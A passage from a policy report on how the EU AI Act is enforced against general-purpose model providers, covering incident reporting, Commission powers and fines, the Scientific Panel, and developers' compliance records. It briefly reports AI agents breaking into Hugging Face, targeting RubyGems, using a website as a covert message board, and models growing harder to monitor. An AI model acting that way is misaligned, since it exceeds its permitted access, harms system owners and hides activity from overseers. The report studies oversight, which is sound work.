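This seems to contradict Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament and one of its lead negotiators on the Act. He complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a Chinese news report from 13 August. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI may have published its post first and notified the Office later, or notified the Office without Benifei knowing.

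Euractiv doesn't give the date of the notification. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) discussed it on 8 September, so OpenAI had filed by then, within about seven weeks of the first news reports. This range is too wide to show whether OpenAI met the Code's five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

It is unclear whether Anthropic filed an incident report. Like OpenAI, it voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but that is not the same as filing a report. The Office found the documents insufficient and then sent its formal requests.

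OpenAI's report doesn't prove that the company had a duty to file one, because a company can also report out of caution. Hennis thinks the Act may not have required the report. Bastians and Herbosch think it did, but warn that future incidents may not be reportable.

Apart from the research exemption, it is also unclear what counts as a serious incident. The Act's definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, lists the same harms as the Code but omits cybersecurity breaches, so the break-in at Hugging Face doesn't obviously fit. Damage to the company's computers might count as harm to property, and a leak of personal data might breach fundamental rights. An escape that staff stop before it does any harm probably wouldn't count, although it could reveal just as much about weak security.

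OpenAI seems to interpret the duty narrowly. In September, independent researchers revealed that in May its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI hadn't filed a formal report about this. OpenAI says the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws. OpenAI also didn't report a case in which its agents used a German-language website as a makeshift message board. Euractiv's headline describes the missing RubyGems report as a failure to follow EU rules, but the article says the law isn't clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

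## What can the European Commission enforce, and what has it done so far?

If OpenAI should have reported the RubyGems incident, only the European Commission can penalise the company, because the Commission has exclusive jurisdiction over the rules for general-purpose models (Orrick, 2024).

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from a provider, evaluate its model, require it to take measures, and fine it. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the first three powers as steps meant to escalate, each backed by fines. Public reports up to early December 2026 show the Commission using only the power to demand information.

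### Requests for information

The Commission can ask a provider for the documentation the Act already requires, and for anything else it needs to check compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, a request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may reply, but the provider remains responsible for what they send. The AI Office can hold what the Act calls a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission requests information, asks for access to a model or requires measures.

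A company that ignores a request for information risks a fine, though it may get a second chance. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission can follow an unanswered request with a new one, then fine the company if it still doesn't reply. According to Mätzler, the first requests were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition cases, the Commission uses that name for requests that companies may decline to answer, unlike requests made by formal decision. But Article 91 of the AI Act doesn't distinguish between the two kinds, so a company that waited for a second request could be fined for ignoring the first.

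### Evaluating a model

The AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance if the answers to its requests for information are insufficient. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, and the European Commission's *Article 92* page doesn't list an earlier request for information as a condition. In both cases, the office must first consult the AI Board, which includes representatives of the member states.

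The Act mentions access to a model through an API or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules that took effect on 10 August 2026, gives the details. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. It can inspect and change the system's state while testers are using the model. It can have the same access as the provider's employees, at every level, and the regulation allows for more, as long as the access suits the purpose of the evaluation.

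Companies have voluntarily given few outside evaluators that much access. The Commission may also set a minimum speed for the connection, so the provider can't undermine the evaluation by offering a slow one. A million test questions would take about 12 days at one question a second, but less than three hours at 100 a second.

The Commission may require the provider to switch off any logging that could record what the evaluators do, because the provider could otherwise see which dangers the Commission suspects. Switching off logs also makes theft harder to detect, and evaluators with access to the model's weights are an attractive target for thieves. The regulation allows the Commission to have logging switched off only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require.

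The Commission can hire independent experts to evaluate models. To judge their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider whether they have evaluated models for the Commission before. The experts declare their interests and need adequate security for confidential information. A provider can object to an expert who doesn't meet the criteria.

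These rules will probably make recruitment difficult. Many of the people who know how to test the most capable models work for organisations that developers have recently hired to do that testing. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude them, but the Commission would have to explain why a contract with one developer doesn't affect an expert's judgement of that developer or a rival.

### Requiring a provider to act

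The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists the measures the Commission can require:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the representative in the EU;
- safeguards against a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it;
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The first item leaves out Article 55, which contains the duties on testing, security and incident reports. Suppose the AI Office learns from a company's own documents that the weights of its best model are on a poorly protected server. On the wording of Article 93, the Commission apparently can't order the company to protect the server better unless it evaluates the model first. Evaluations therefore matter a great deal, because without one the Commission can only ask for voluntary changes or take a fairly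 drastic step, either restricting the model's availability or pursuing a fine for breaching Article 55.

If, during a structured dialogue, the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to add safeguards, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour. He thinks the procedure could work well if the Commission uses it early and openly, but warns that companies will take note if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances.

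Withdrawing a model stops further supply, while recalling it also affects customers who already have it. A company that runs the model on its own servers can do both by switching it off for customers in the EU. Neither measure works well for a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier raised the possibility of a recall on 11 September 2026, when a journalist asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission hadn't previously mentioned this power publicly in connection with specific incidents. Regnier also said that the Act was "fully enforced", although the Commission was then known only to have sent requests for information under it.

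### How large can a fine be?

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, as the European Commission's *Article 101* page sets out. If T is the turnover:

maximum fine = the larger of 0.03 × T and €15 million

Three percent of a company's turnover equals €15 million when turnover is €500 million. The maximum stays at €15 million for companies below that level and rises with turnover for those above it.

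| Worldwide turnover | 3 per cent of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €50 million | €1.5 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |
| €300 billion | €9 billion | €9 billion |

For the smallest company in the table, the maximum fine is 30 per cent of a year's turnover. The Commission would have trouble justifying a fine that large, because fines must be proportionate. Christoph estimates that Google's parent company, Alphabet, could be fined more than €9 billion, based on the turnover of the whole group, most of which has little to do with selling models. Article 101 refers to the provider's turnover, but it is unclear whether this includes the rest of the provider's corporate group, so a group that develops its models in a small subsidiary might contest the calculation.

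The maximum fine is the same whether a company breaches its duties, ignores a request or gives a misleading answer, refuses access for an evaluation, or fails to carry out a required measure. A company therefore can't lower the maximum by hiding evidence. The Commission can fine a company only if it finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It sets the amount according to the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and takes into account any commitments the company made under the Code of Practice.

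Other EU laws allow larger fines, up to 6 per cent of turnover under the Digital Services Act and 4 per cent under the EU's data protection law, according to Christoph. For a large developer, losing the EU market could cost more than the AI Act's fine. Suppose the company with €20 billion in turnover earns a quarter of it in the EU from one model. That is about €13.7 million a day, so after just over six weeks off the market it would have lost more in sales than the maximum fine of €600 million.

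### From an accusation to a fine

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond. Under Regulation 2026/1755, the company has at least 21 days to respond in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with other people's business secrets redacted. Outside lawyers and technical experts appointed by the company can see most of the file without these redactions, provided they don't pass on what they read.

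Three weeks isn't long for a case that could cost €600 million, although the Commission can set a longer deadline and extend it on request. The company can also challenge the fine in the Court of Justice of the EU, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, and each investigative step restarts the period. If a company stopped breaching the Act on 1 March 2027, the Commission would have until 1 March 2032 to fine it. If the Commission sent the company a request for information about the breach on 1 March 2030, the deadline would move to 1 March 2035. Further steps could extend the deadline to 1 March 2037 at the latest, not counting time spent in court.

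### Can the Commission stop a release?

Regulation 2026/1755 also allows the Commission to take urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. It must also make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.

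This is the closest thing the EU has to a veto over a model's release, because the Commission can in principle act before customers get the model.

To order a company to delay a release, the Commission needs to know about the problem in time. For the 400-billion-parameter model planned for release on 1 June 2027, the AI Office receives the company's Framework on 1 March but the Model Report only on the day of release. Suppose that on 10 May an employee uses the AI Office's whistleblower tool to report that the company has raised the start of its second cyber tier from 50 break-ins to 75 without a good reason. On 12 May the Office sends the company a request for information, with a week to reply. If the reply confirms this, the Commission has 13 days to order the company to wait. Without the whistleblower, the Commission might not have found out until June.

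The company could object that it can't infringe Article 55 before release, because the research exemption still applies to the model. It could also challenge the interim measure itself. Article 93 doesn't mention interim measures, and the Commission based its regulation on provisions that require detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines. The company could argue that an order to keep a product off the market goes beyond both. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model's availability, so the regulation only lets it do this faster. The Commission probably has the stronger argument when the danger is serious.

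### The Scientific Panel's alerts

The Commission also gets warnings from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) says the Commission appointed them on 1 June 2026. The Commission's list of members includes Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who both helped write the Code's safety chapter, and Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the proposal for auditing whole companies. Most members work at universities, and they serve for two years.

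The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the alert must describe the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but it doesn't have to.

An alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members, which is 31 if all 60 seats are filled. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which sets the panel's rules, justifies this threshold by the serious consequences an alert can have for a provider. Members can start work on an alert without waiting for the AI Office, but the rules provide payment only for tasks the Office requests. Experts with other jobs would therefore have to investigate a fast-moving danger unpaid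 and then persuade at least 30 colleagues to support the alert.

The panel can't demand documents directly from a company. With the support of a third of the panel (20 members), a member in charge of a task can ask the Commission to do so. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and only the few members working on the task see the company's response. This protects trade secrets, but most members would have to vote on an alert without seeing all the evidence.

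The Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, doesn't mention any alert.

### The first four months

The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

Two days later, Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had asked developers how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft by people or by AI. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen confirmed that only some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, because the Commission was already in close contact with others.

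The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. These were developers that hadn't published a summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright.

On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about models escaping human control, the difficulty of monitoring them, and "recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps build more capable AI. Virkkunen told the panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, Constantin reports. In an interview published by 12 October, Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and said several Chinese companies had also received requests. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) also quotes her as saying that if a company calls its own system very dangerous, it shouldn't put it on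 the market.

In Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen listed security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models' use as subjects of the requests, much as in August, and didn't name any companies. Euronews linked the requests to the summer's break-ins, but the subjects are broader, and most would make sense even if no model had ever escaped. Christoph had written in May that the AI Office could either begin with routine questions to many companies or wait for something to go wrong. Something did go wrong before the requests went out, but the Office's questions still seem fairly routine.

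In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, including how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, which summarises a report by the news outlet Rapporteur.

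The question about monitoring affects how far the Commission can rely on the other answers. A company can report only the incidents it notices. If its staff can no longer follow what a model is doing, the company's count may be honest but far too low.

These reports mention no evaluation of a model, formal proceeding or fine by early December 2026. The Commission could have started an evaluation privately, since Article 92 doesn't require it to announce one. But an open letter that Uuk summarised on 24 November still called on the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines, so whoever wrote it evidently didn't think the Commission had done so.

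Four months is too short to call this weak enforcement. The Commission opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act within months of the duties taking effect in August 2023, and then against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that they made platforms take the law more seriously. The comparable test for AI models is whether the Commission opens a case when a company's answers aren't good enough.

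### Does the AI Office have enough people?

Stan reported on the eve of enforcement that the team had 36 people. Virkkunen had earlier said that the whole AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe. The figures of 36 and over 40 may differ because of the date or the counting method. Either way, a few dozen people have to read the companies' Frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports, follow up the requests for information and prepare any evaluations.

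Christoph considers this too few staff. The Commission's team for the Digital Services Act was larger and had years of experience with competition cases. The AI Office has also gained responsibility for many AI systems whose developers built the underlying model themselves. Christoph cites a report in which Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

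Pour Demain is also behind the open letter to the EU's national leaders, together with The Future Society and CeSIA. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. They argue that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, for example on how much compute a company used and how its model performed in tests.

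A model that took 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train belongs in the systemic-risk category. If its developer underestimates the total by 20 per cent, the estimate is 9.6 × 10^24, just below the 10^25 threshold. The Commission accepts errors of up to 30 per cent, so this estimate would be within the permitted margin. The AI Office can ask for the training records, but it first needs a reason to think the model is worth checking.

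Tax offices also rely on self-declaration, and it works tolerably well because they inspect some returns closely and punish people who lie. The Commission has similar powers on paper. It can fine a company for a misleading answer, and employees can use its whistleblower tool to contradict their employer. But it hasn't yet been seen to inspect companies' declarations closely.

When asked whether the EU had the technical ability to enforce the rules, Commissioner Virkkunen pointed to support from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. She also said that from August 2026 companies would have to answer requests and, where necessary, give access to their models. The Commission has since added the Scientific Panel and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

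Compulsory access means an evaluator no longer depends on a company's goodwill, but the AI Office still needs people who can use that access. Evaluating a leading model with employee-level access requires specialists who could probably earn far more at the company they are examining, and who have no recent contracts that cast doubt on their independence. Hiring outside experts can make up for some of the shortage, but the AI Office needs enough skilled staff of its own to choose them, judge their findings and defend a decision in court.

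## How have developers complied so far?

The European Commission lists 21 developers that had signed the Code of Practice by September 2026. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no model with systemic risk, so that chapter doesn't affect them yet.

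Meta refused to sign the EU AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainties, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance*. Meta still has the same legal duties as the signatories.

None of the leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, is on the list.

The number of signatories is slightly uncertain. In February 2026 the newsletter issue *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* gave a total of 29, but the Commission's September list had seven fewer, even including xAI. The Commission warns that new names can take time to appear, but that wouldn't explain a fall. Some companies may have withdrawn, or the two sources may count signatories differently.

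### The training summaries

The public summary of training content is the easiest duty for outsiders to check, because every provider must publish one.

Providers were slow to comply. In December 2025, four months after the duty began, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that there were no meaningful summaries for OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 or Mistral's latest models. OpenAI and Google had put only very brief descriptions of their data in the model cards, the information sheets developers publish with a model.

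Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched exhaustively and found just five public summaries of training content by 12 January 2026. They developed 242 checks, including 46 on scraped data and 14 on user data. Each summary gets one grade for transparency, which covers whether it is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and another for usefulness, which covers whether people can find it, understand it and act on it. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that only the summary for Microsoft's Phi failed.

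Two of the researchers work at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, which has continued the search. The lab's August count comes from its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), and its December count comes from its public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*.

| Date | Summaries found | Models that seem to lack one |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | 5 | No count |
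| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 |

After enforcement began, the number of published summaries rose from 39 in August to 80 in December, while the number missing rose from 20 to 46. The share published therefore fell slightly, from 66 to 63 per cent. Some of the new summaries cover old models. Microsoft has published summaries for Phi-1 and Phi-2, which it released in 2023 and didn't have to document before August 2027.

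All 46 models listed as lacking a summary come from companies that signed the Code, including 14 from Google and six from Anthropic. This doesn't show that signatories comply less than other companies, because several signatories release many models and the list has gaps. The Chinese developers Alibaba and Moonshot, for example, are not listed among providers with or without summaries, although in August the lab had mentioned recent models from both.

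Some of the 46 may not need a summary of their own. OpenAI has published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Accountability Lab concedes that one summary could be enough if Sol is a version of Luna. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 three days after the duties began. If Opus 4.1 came from the same main training run as Opus 4, which Anthropic was already selling, the Commission would treat the two as one model with a 2027 deadline. The lab calls its list preliminary, and it can't settle such cases without training records.

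The summaries vary a lot in quality. Of the 64 that the AI Accountability Lab had graded by December, the best came from small or open-source developers such as Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative and OpenLLM France. OpenAI's six summaries all received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's eight received similar grades. Overall, 27 of the 64 got a D+ or worse for usefulness.

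In August the lab described problems with the providers' training-data summaries. Many providers said they had used Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, without saying which version, so nobody could look up which pages it contained. Microsoft wrote that it "may" use a certain method to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it did. Some companies, including Mistral, didn't name their crawlers, so website owners can't easily block them. Google covered whole families of models with one document. OpenAI put its summaries on a general help page, away from its other model documentation.

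According to the lab, the most serious fault was that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for a list of the main ones. The lab graded the summaries on its own reading of the rules, and the AI Office may be more lenient about vague wording. But it would be hard to excuse a missing list, which is the part of the summary that rightsholders need most. The graders also can't see the training data, so they can't tell whether even a clear, complete summary is true.

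Outsiders can check even less of the technical documentation, which goes only to authorities and downstream companies. The closest public evidence is an older analysis, cited by Blankvoort and colleagues, of more than 32,000 documentation pages on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Only 44 per cent of the models there had a model card. But anyone can upload a model to the site, so the figure is weak evidence of what Google or OpenAI has ready for the AI Office.

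### Scoring the safety frameworks

Many developers had published safety frameworks before the Act required anything similar. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, they gave each framework a score and recorded the relevant quotations, their reasons and suggestions for improvement.

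Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. For example, if one company scores 80 and 10 on two equally weighted criteria and another scores 20 and 60, their averages are 45 and 40, but a company that copied the better practice on each would score 70.

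| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating them | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing them | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The peer ceiling suggests that the criteria are realistic, at least up to 54 per cent, because some company has already made each of the commitments it counts. The gap is widest in governance, where AI companies can copy other industries without waiting for new science. Even so, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like an executive risk officer.

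The weakest areas are harder to fix. Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody has identified yet. None reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, because they tended to use words like "severe" without saying what would count as severe. For loss of control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Many also used phrases such as "may consider" to leave open whether they would take steps as important as pausing development.

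Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not match what a company does, that their scores reflect whether a commitment exists more than how good it is, and that scoring involves judgement. A careless company with good lawyers could therefore outscore a careful one that writes little. One of the scorers, Siméon Campos, is also the lead author of the framework from which the benchmark comes. Some companies also had different aims. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that Cohere emphasises risks in particular fields rather than catastrophes, which probably explains part of its low score.

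These documents are also separate from the Frameworks that signatories give the AI Office, which may be more detailed. The study shows what companies were willing to promise in public. Signatories to the EU Code commit to several of the things the study found missing, such as measurable risk tiers.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI, published a later assessment that covers more than documents. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Overall grades ran from C+ for Anthropic to F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The table shows the institute's grades for safety frameworks alongside the AI Accountability Lab's grades for training summaries.

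| Developer | Code of Practice | Summaries: transparency, usefulness | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | C or C+, D+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Signed | C+, D+ | C+ |
| Google | Signed | C+, C | C |
| Meta | Refused | C, D+ | C- |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | C or C+, C | D |
| Alibaba | Not on the list | None graded | D- |
| Z.ai | Not on the list | None graded | D- |
| DeepSeek | Not on the list | D+, D+ | F |
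| Mistral | Signed | C, C | F |

Whether a company signed the Code is a poor predictor of its grade. Meta refused to sign but got a better grade for its framework than xAI, which signed the relevant chapter, and Mistral, which signed the whole Code. Mistral's F may be based on incomplete information, though. The institute wants it to publish a full framework, but the Code usually lets a signatory keep its Framework confidential, so Mistral may have given the AI Office something that the experts never saw.

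Developers show little sign of general improvement. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had already concluded in December that even the strongest companies lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight. Of the eight companies that appear in both editions, Meta received a higher overall grade, four received lower grades and three stayed the same. The comparison isn't exact, because the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use.

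The experts also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. Signatories set their own risk limits under the Code, so a company that has become more tolerant of risk can set looser limits in its Framework.

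Outsiders have rarely been able to check whether companies follow their own frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes this to the frameworks' short history and a lack of public information and standardised external audits.

### What OpenAI has made public

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for both the EU Code and SB 53, California's law on advanced AI. For EU purposes, the document is the public summary of the Framework that the Code requires. It gives outsiders a rare look at how one signatory has turned the Code's requirements into company policy.

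OpenAI covers the Code's four named risks and sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A model reaches the second cyber tier if it substantially helps small organisations scale up attacks, for example by automating an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches the third if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI says it has treated models as having reached a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had.

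OpenAI also names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider of its systemic-risk models in the EU and makes the Irish company's board responsible for overseeing the risks. It promises to publish a changelog, with reasons, within 30 days of any material update to the framework. If OpenAI loosened a tier just before a release, the public could find out, but perhaps not until a month after the release.

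Several things the Code requires in a Framework are missing from the public version. OpenAI has no tiers for harmful manipulation, although signatories have to define measurable tiers for all four risks. It argues that monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing before release. This argument has some merit, because an influence campaign can depend on hundreds of accounts working together, which a test of the model alone won't show. But under the Code, monitoring can't replace an assessment before release.

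The tiers are also hard for outsiders to apply. OpenAI gives no figure like the 50 break-ins in the earlier example, so a reader who knew a model's test scores still couldn't tell which tier it belonged in. OpenAI doesn't say when it expects to reach a higher tier or which safeguards each tier requires. It says it "may" seek input from outside experts, a much weaker promise than the Code's general rule on external evaluation.

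Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI put all of this in the confidential version. If it didn't, the AI Office has good reason to object, at least to the missing tiers for manipulation.

The same problem affects Model Reports. OpenAI says it records its assessments in these reports and publishes details in system cards, longer documents about a model's tests and safeguards. A system card can be informative, but the company decides what goes into it. Unless a company discloses this, the public can't learn how large a safety margin it used, why it judged the remaining risk acceptable, or whether it relied on an exception to skip outside testing.

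### The Signatory Taskforce

By February 2026, the AI Office had set up a Signatory Taskforce, which it chairs, for signatories to discuss how to apply the Code. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes the Taskforce's meeting on 17 July 2026, two weeks before enforcement began.

A "marginal-risk" clause in a company's Framework allows it to go ahead with a more dangerous model if a competitor has already released one that may be unsafe. The reasoning is that another dangerous model adds little risk when people can already use one. This can be true of a single release, but it works badly as a general rule. If company A releases a risky model, B can cite A to justify a slightly riskier one, and A can then cite B. Each step looks small, but after ten steps the models may be far more dangerous than either company would have accepted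 at the start.

The AI Office told signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Those conditions leave much open to dispute, especially as some of the companies that weakened their promises to pause now make those promises depend on what competitors do. Stelling and colleagues had warned that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry lower its standards.

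The AI Office also presented ways to improve risk assessments with data on how people use a model after release. It reminded signatories that rightsholders must be able to find out about the signatories' crawlers and how they treat opt-outs. Three weeks later, the AI Accountability Lab was still finding summaries that didn't name the crawlers, although a company may name them elsewhere on its website.

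The Taskforce lets the AI Office correct companies without opening a case. Its weakness is that Meta and the leading Chinese developers aren't signatories, so the Office has to reach them by other means.

### Late releases and compliance costs

The rules could also disadvantage Europeans if developers release products late in the EU or not at all. Companies have done this, but the best-known early cases had other causes. Google postponed its chatbot Bard in the EU in 2023 after Ireland's privacy regulator raised concerns. Meta held back its AI assistant in 2024 after the same regulator asked it to delay training on Facebook and Instagram posts. Apple withheld several AI features that year and blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. All three cases came before the AI Act's duties for model developers began in August 2025.

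A model can also be unavailable for reasons unrelated to Europe. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic's Fable 5 suspended under an export-control directive, within days of the model's release, according to the Future of Life Institute.

A company that blames "European regulation" for a delay could mean any of several laws, so it matters which duty the company says it couldn't meet in time. Comparing the EU with the UK helps a little. British privacy law is still close to the EU's, so privacy is a less likely explanation if a product launches in the UK but not in the EU. But the comparison can't distinguish between the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act as causes, because neither applies in Britain.

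Compliance spending is just as hard to assign to one law. OpenAI wrote a single framework for the EU and California, and most of the testing behind it would serve both. CSET thinks companies are unlikely to train separate models for different jurisdictions just to avoid the Act, because training is expensive. If so, work done to satisfy the EU partly benefits customers elsewhere, and it would be misleading to count all of it as a cost to Europe.

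Tech Policy Press argues that producing training summaries can't be that hard if small research teams manage it. That is convincing about the paperwork, but small open-source teams often have nothing to hide about their data. For a large developer, the main expense may come after publication, if a rightsholder recognizes a listed website and consults a lawyer. The AI Accountability Lab noted that the summaries it had read by August mentioned none of the data sources in current lawsuits over AI training.

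### How much of this is the Act's doing?

Developers' safety frameworks are less a response to the Act than the dates suggest. Anthropic and OpenAI both had one in 2023, before the Act became law, and other companies followed after a summit in Seoul in 2024. When Anthropic announced that it would sign the Code, it described the Code's Frameworks as building on its own existing policy. In *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), OpenAI similarly says that it has tested its models extensively and brought in outside experts "for years". Both companies like to present themselves as having been responsible all along, but they did have frameworks before the Act.

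California's SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in response to that law. Because the EU Code requires so little publication, some of what the public can now read may be due more to California's law than to the EU's rules. The two sets of rules overlap so much that companies can often meet both with the same work. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that US state and foreign rules share a core of safety frameworks, public disclosure, risk assessment and risk reduction.

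Meta's case shows how hard it is to tell why developers act. It published a more detailed framework in the months before the EU and US deadlines, although it had refused to sign the Code. It may have been preparing for the AI Act, for SB 53 or for both, or catching up with its competitors.

The Act's influence is easier to see where no other law requires the same thing. OpenAI has committed to consider updating its reports on its most capable models every six months, but only for models the Act covers. The training summaries are better evidence, because companies would otherwise have little reason to fill in the EU's template. Researchers found five summaries in the first five months of the duty to publish them, when nobody could be fined for leaving them out, and 39 within days of the start of enforcement.

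The change among Chinese developers came later still. In early August the lab found a summary from only one, MiniMax. Later that month the Commission sent its copyright questions, some to developers that hadn't published a summary. By December the lab had also found summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. Better searching may explain part of the increase. Nobody has said which companies received the Commission's questions, but enforcement is the most likely reason for the rest.

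## How did public trust become a reason to regulate AI?

EU officials want the AI Act to increase public trust in AI, as well as change what developers test and publish. The European Commission has argued since 2018 that people will be reluctant to use AI if they don't trust it, and since 2020 that a law would help them trust it. It first applied this argument to AI in general, from medical diagnosis to public services, and only later to general-purpose models.

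### From ethics guidelines to a law

Public trust was a reason for EU regulation before the European Commission had an AI policy. In Recital 7 of the 2016 General Data Protection Regulation, lawmakers wrote that the digital economy needed people's trust to develop. In *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), the EU's first AI strategy, the Commission called that regulation "a major step for building trust" and hoped that Europe's approach would give it a competitive edge.

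The strategy mostly aimed to increase the use of AI. In 2017 only 25 per cent of large companies in the EU and 10 per cent of small and medium-sized ones analysed big data, and the Commission feared that European industry would fall behind. It mainly proposed more money, skills and data, but it also saw trust as a condition for wider use. It expected safe products and compensation for victims to build "user trust and social acceptance", and thought people also needed to understand how AI worked. It considered retraining workers crucial to acceptance too, which rules about AI products can't achieve. The Commission planned ethics guidelines and promised to review existing laws if necessary, but didn't propose an AI law at this stage.

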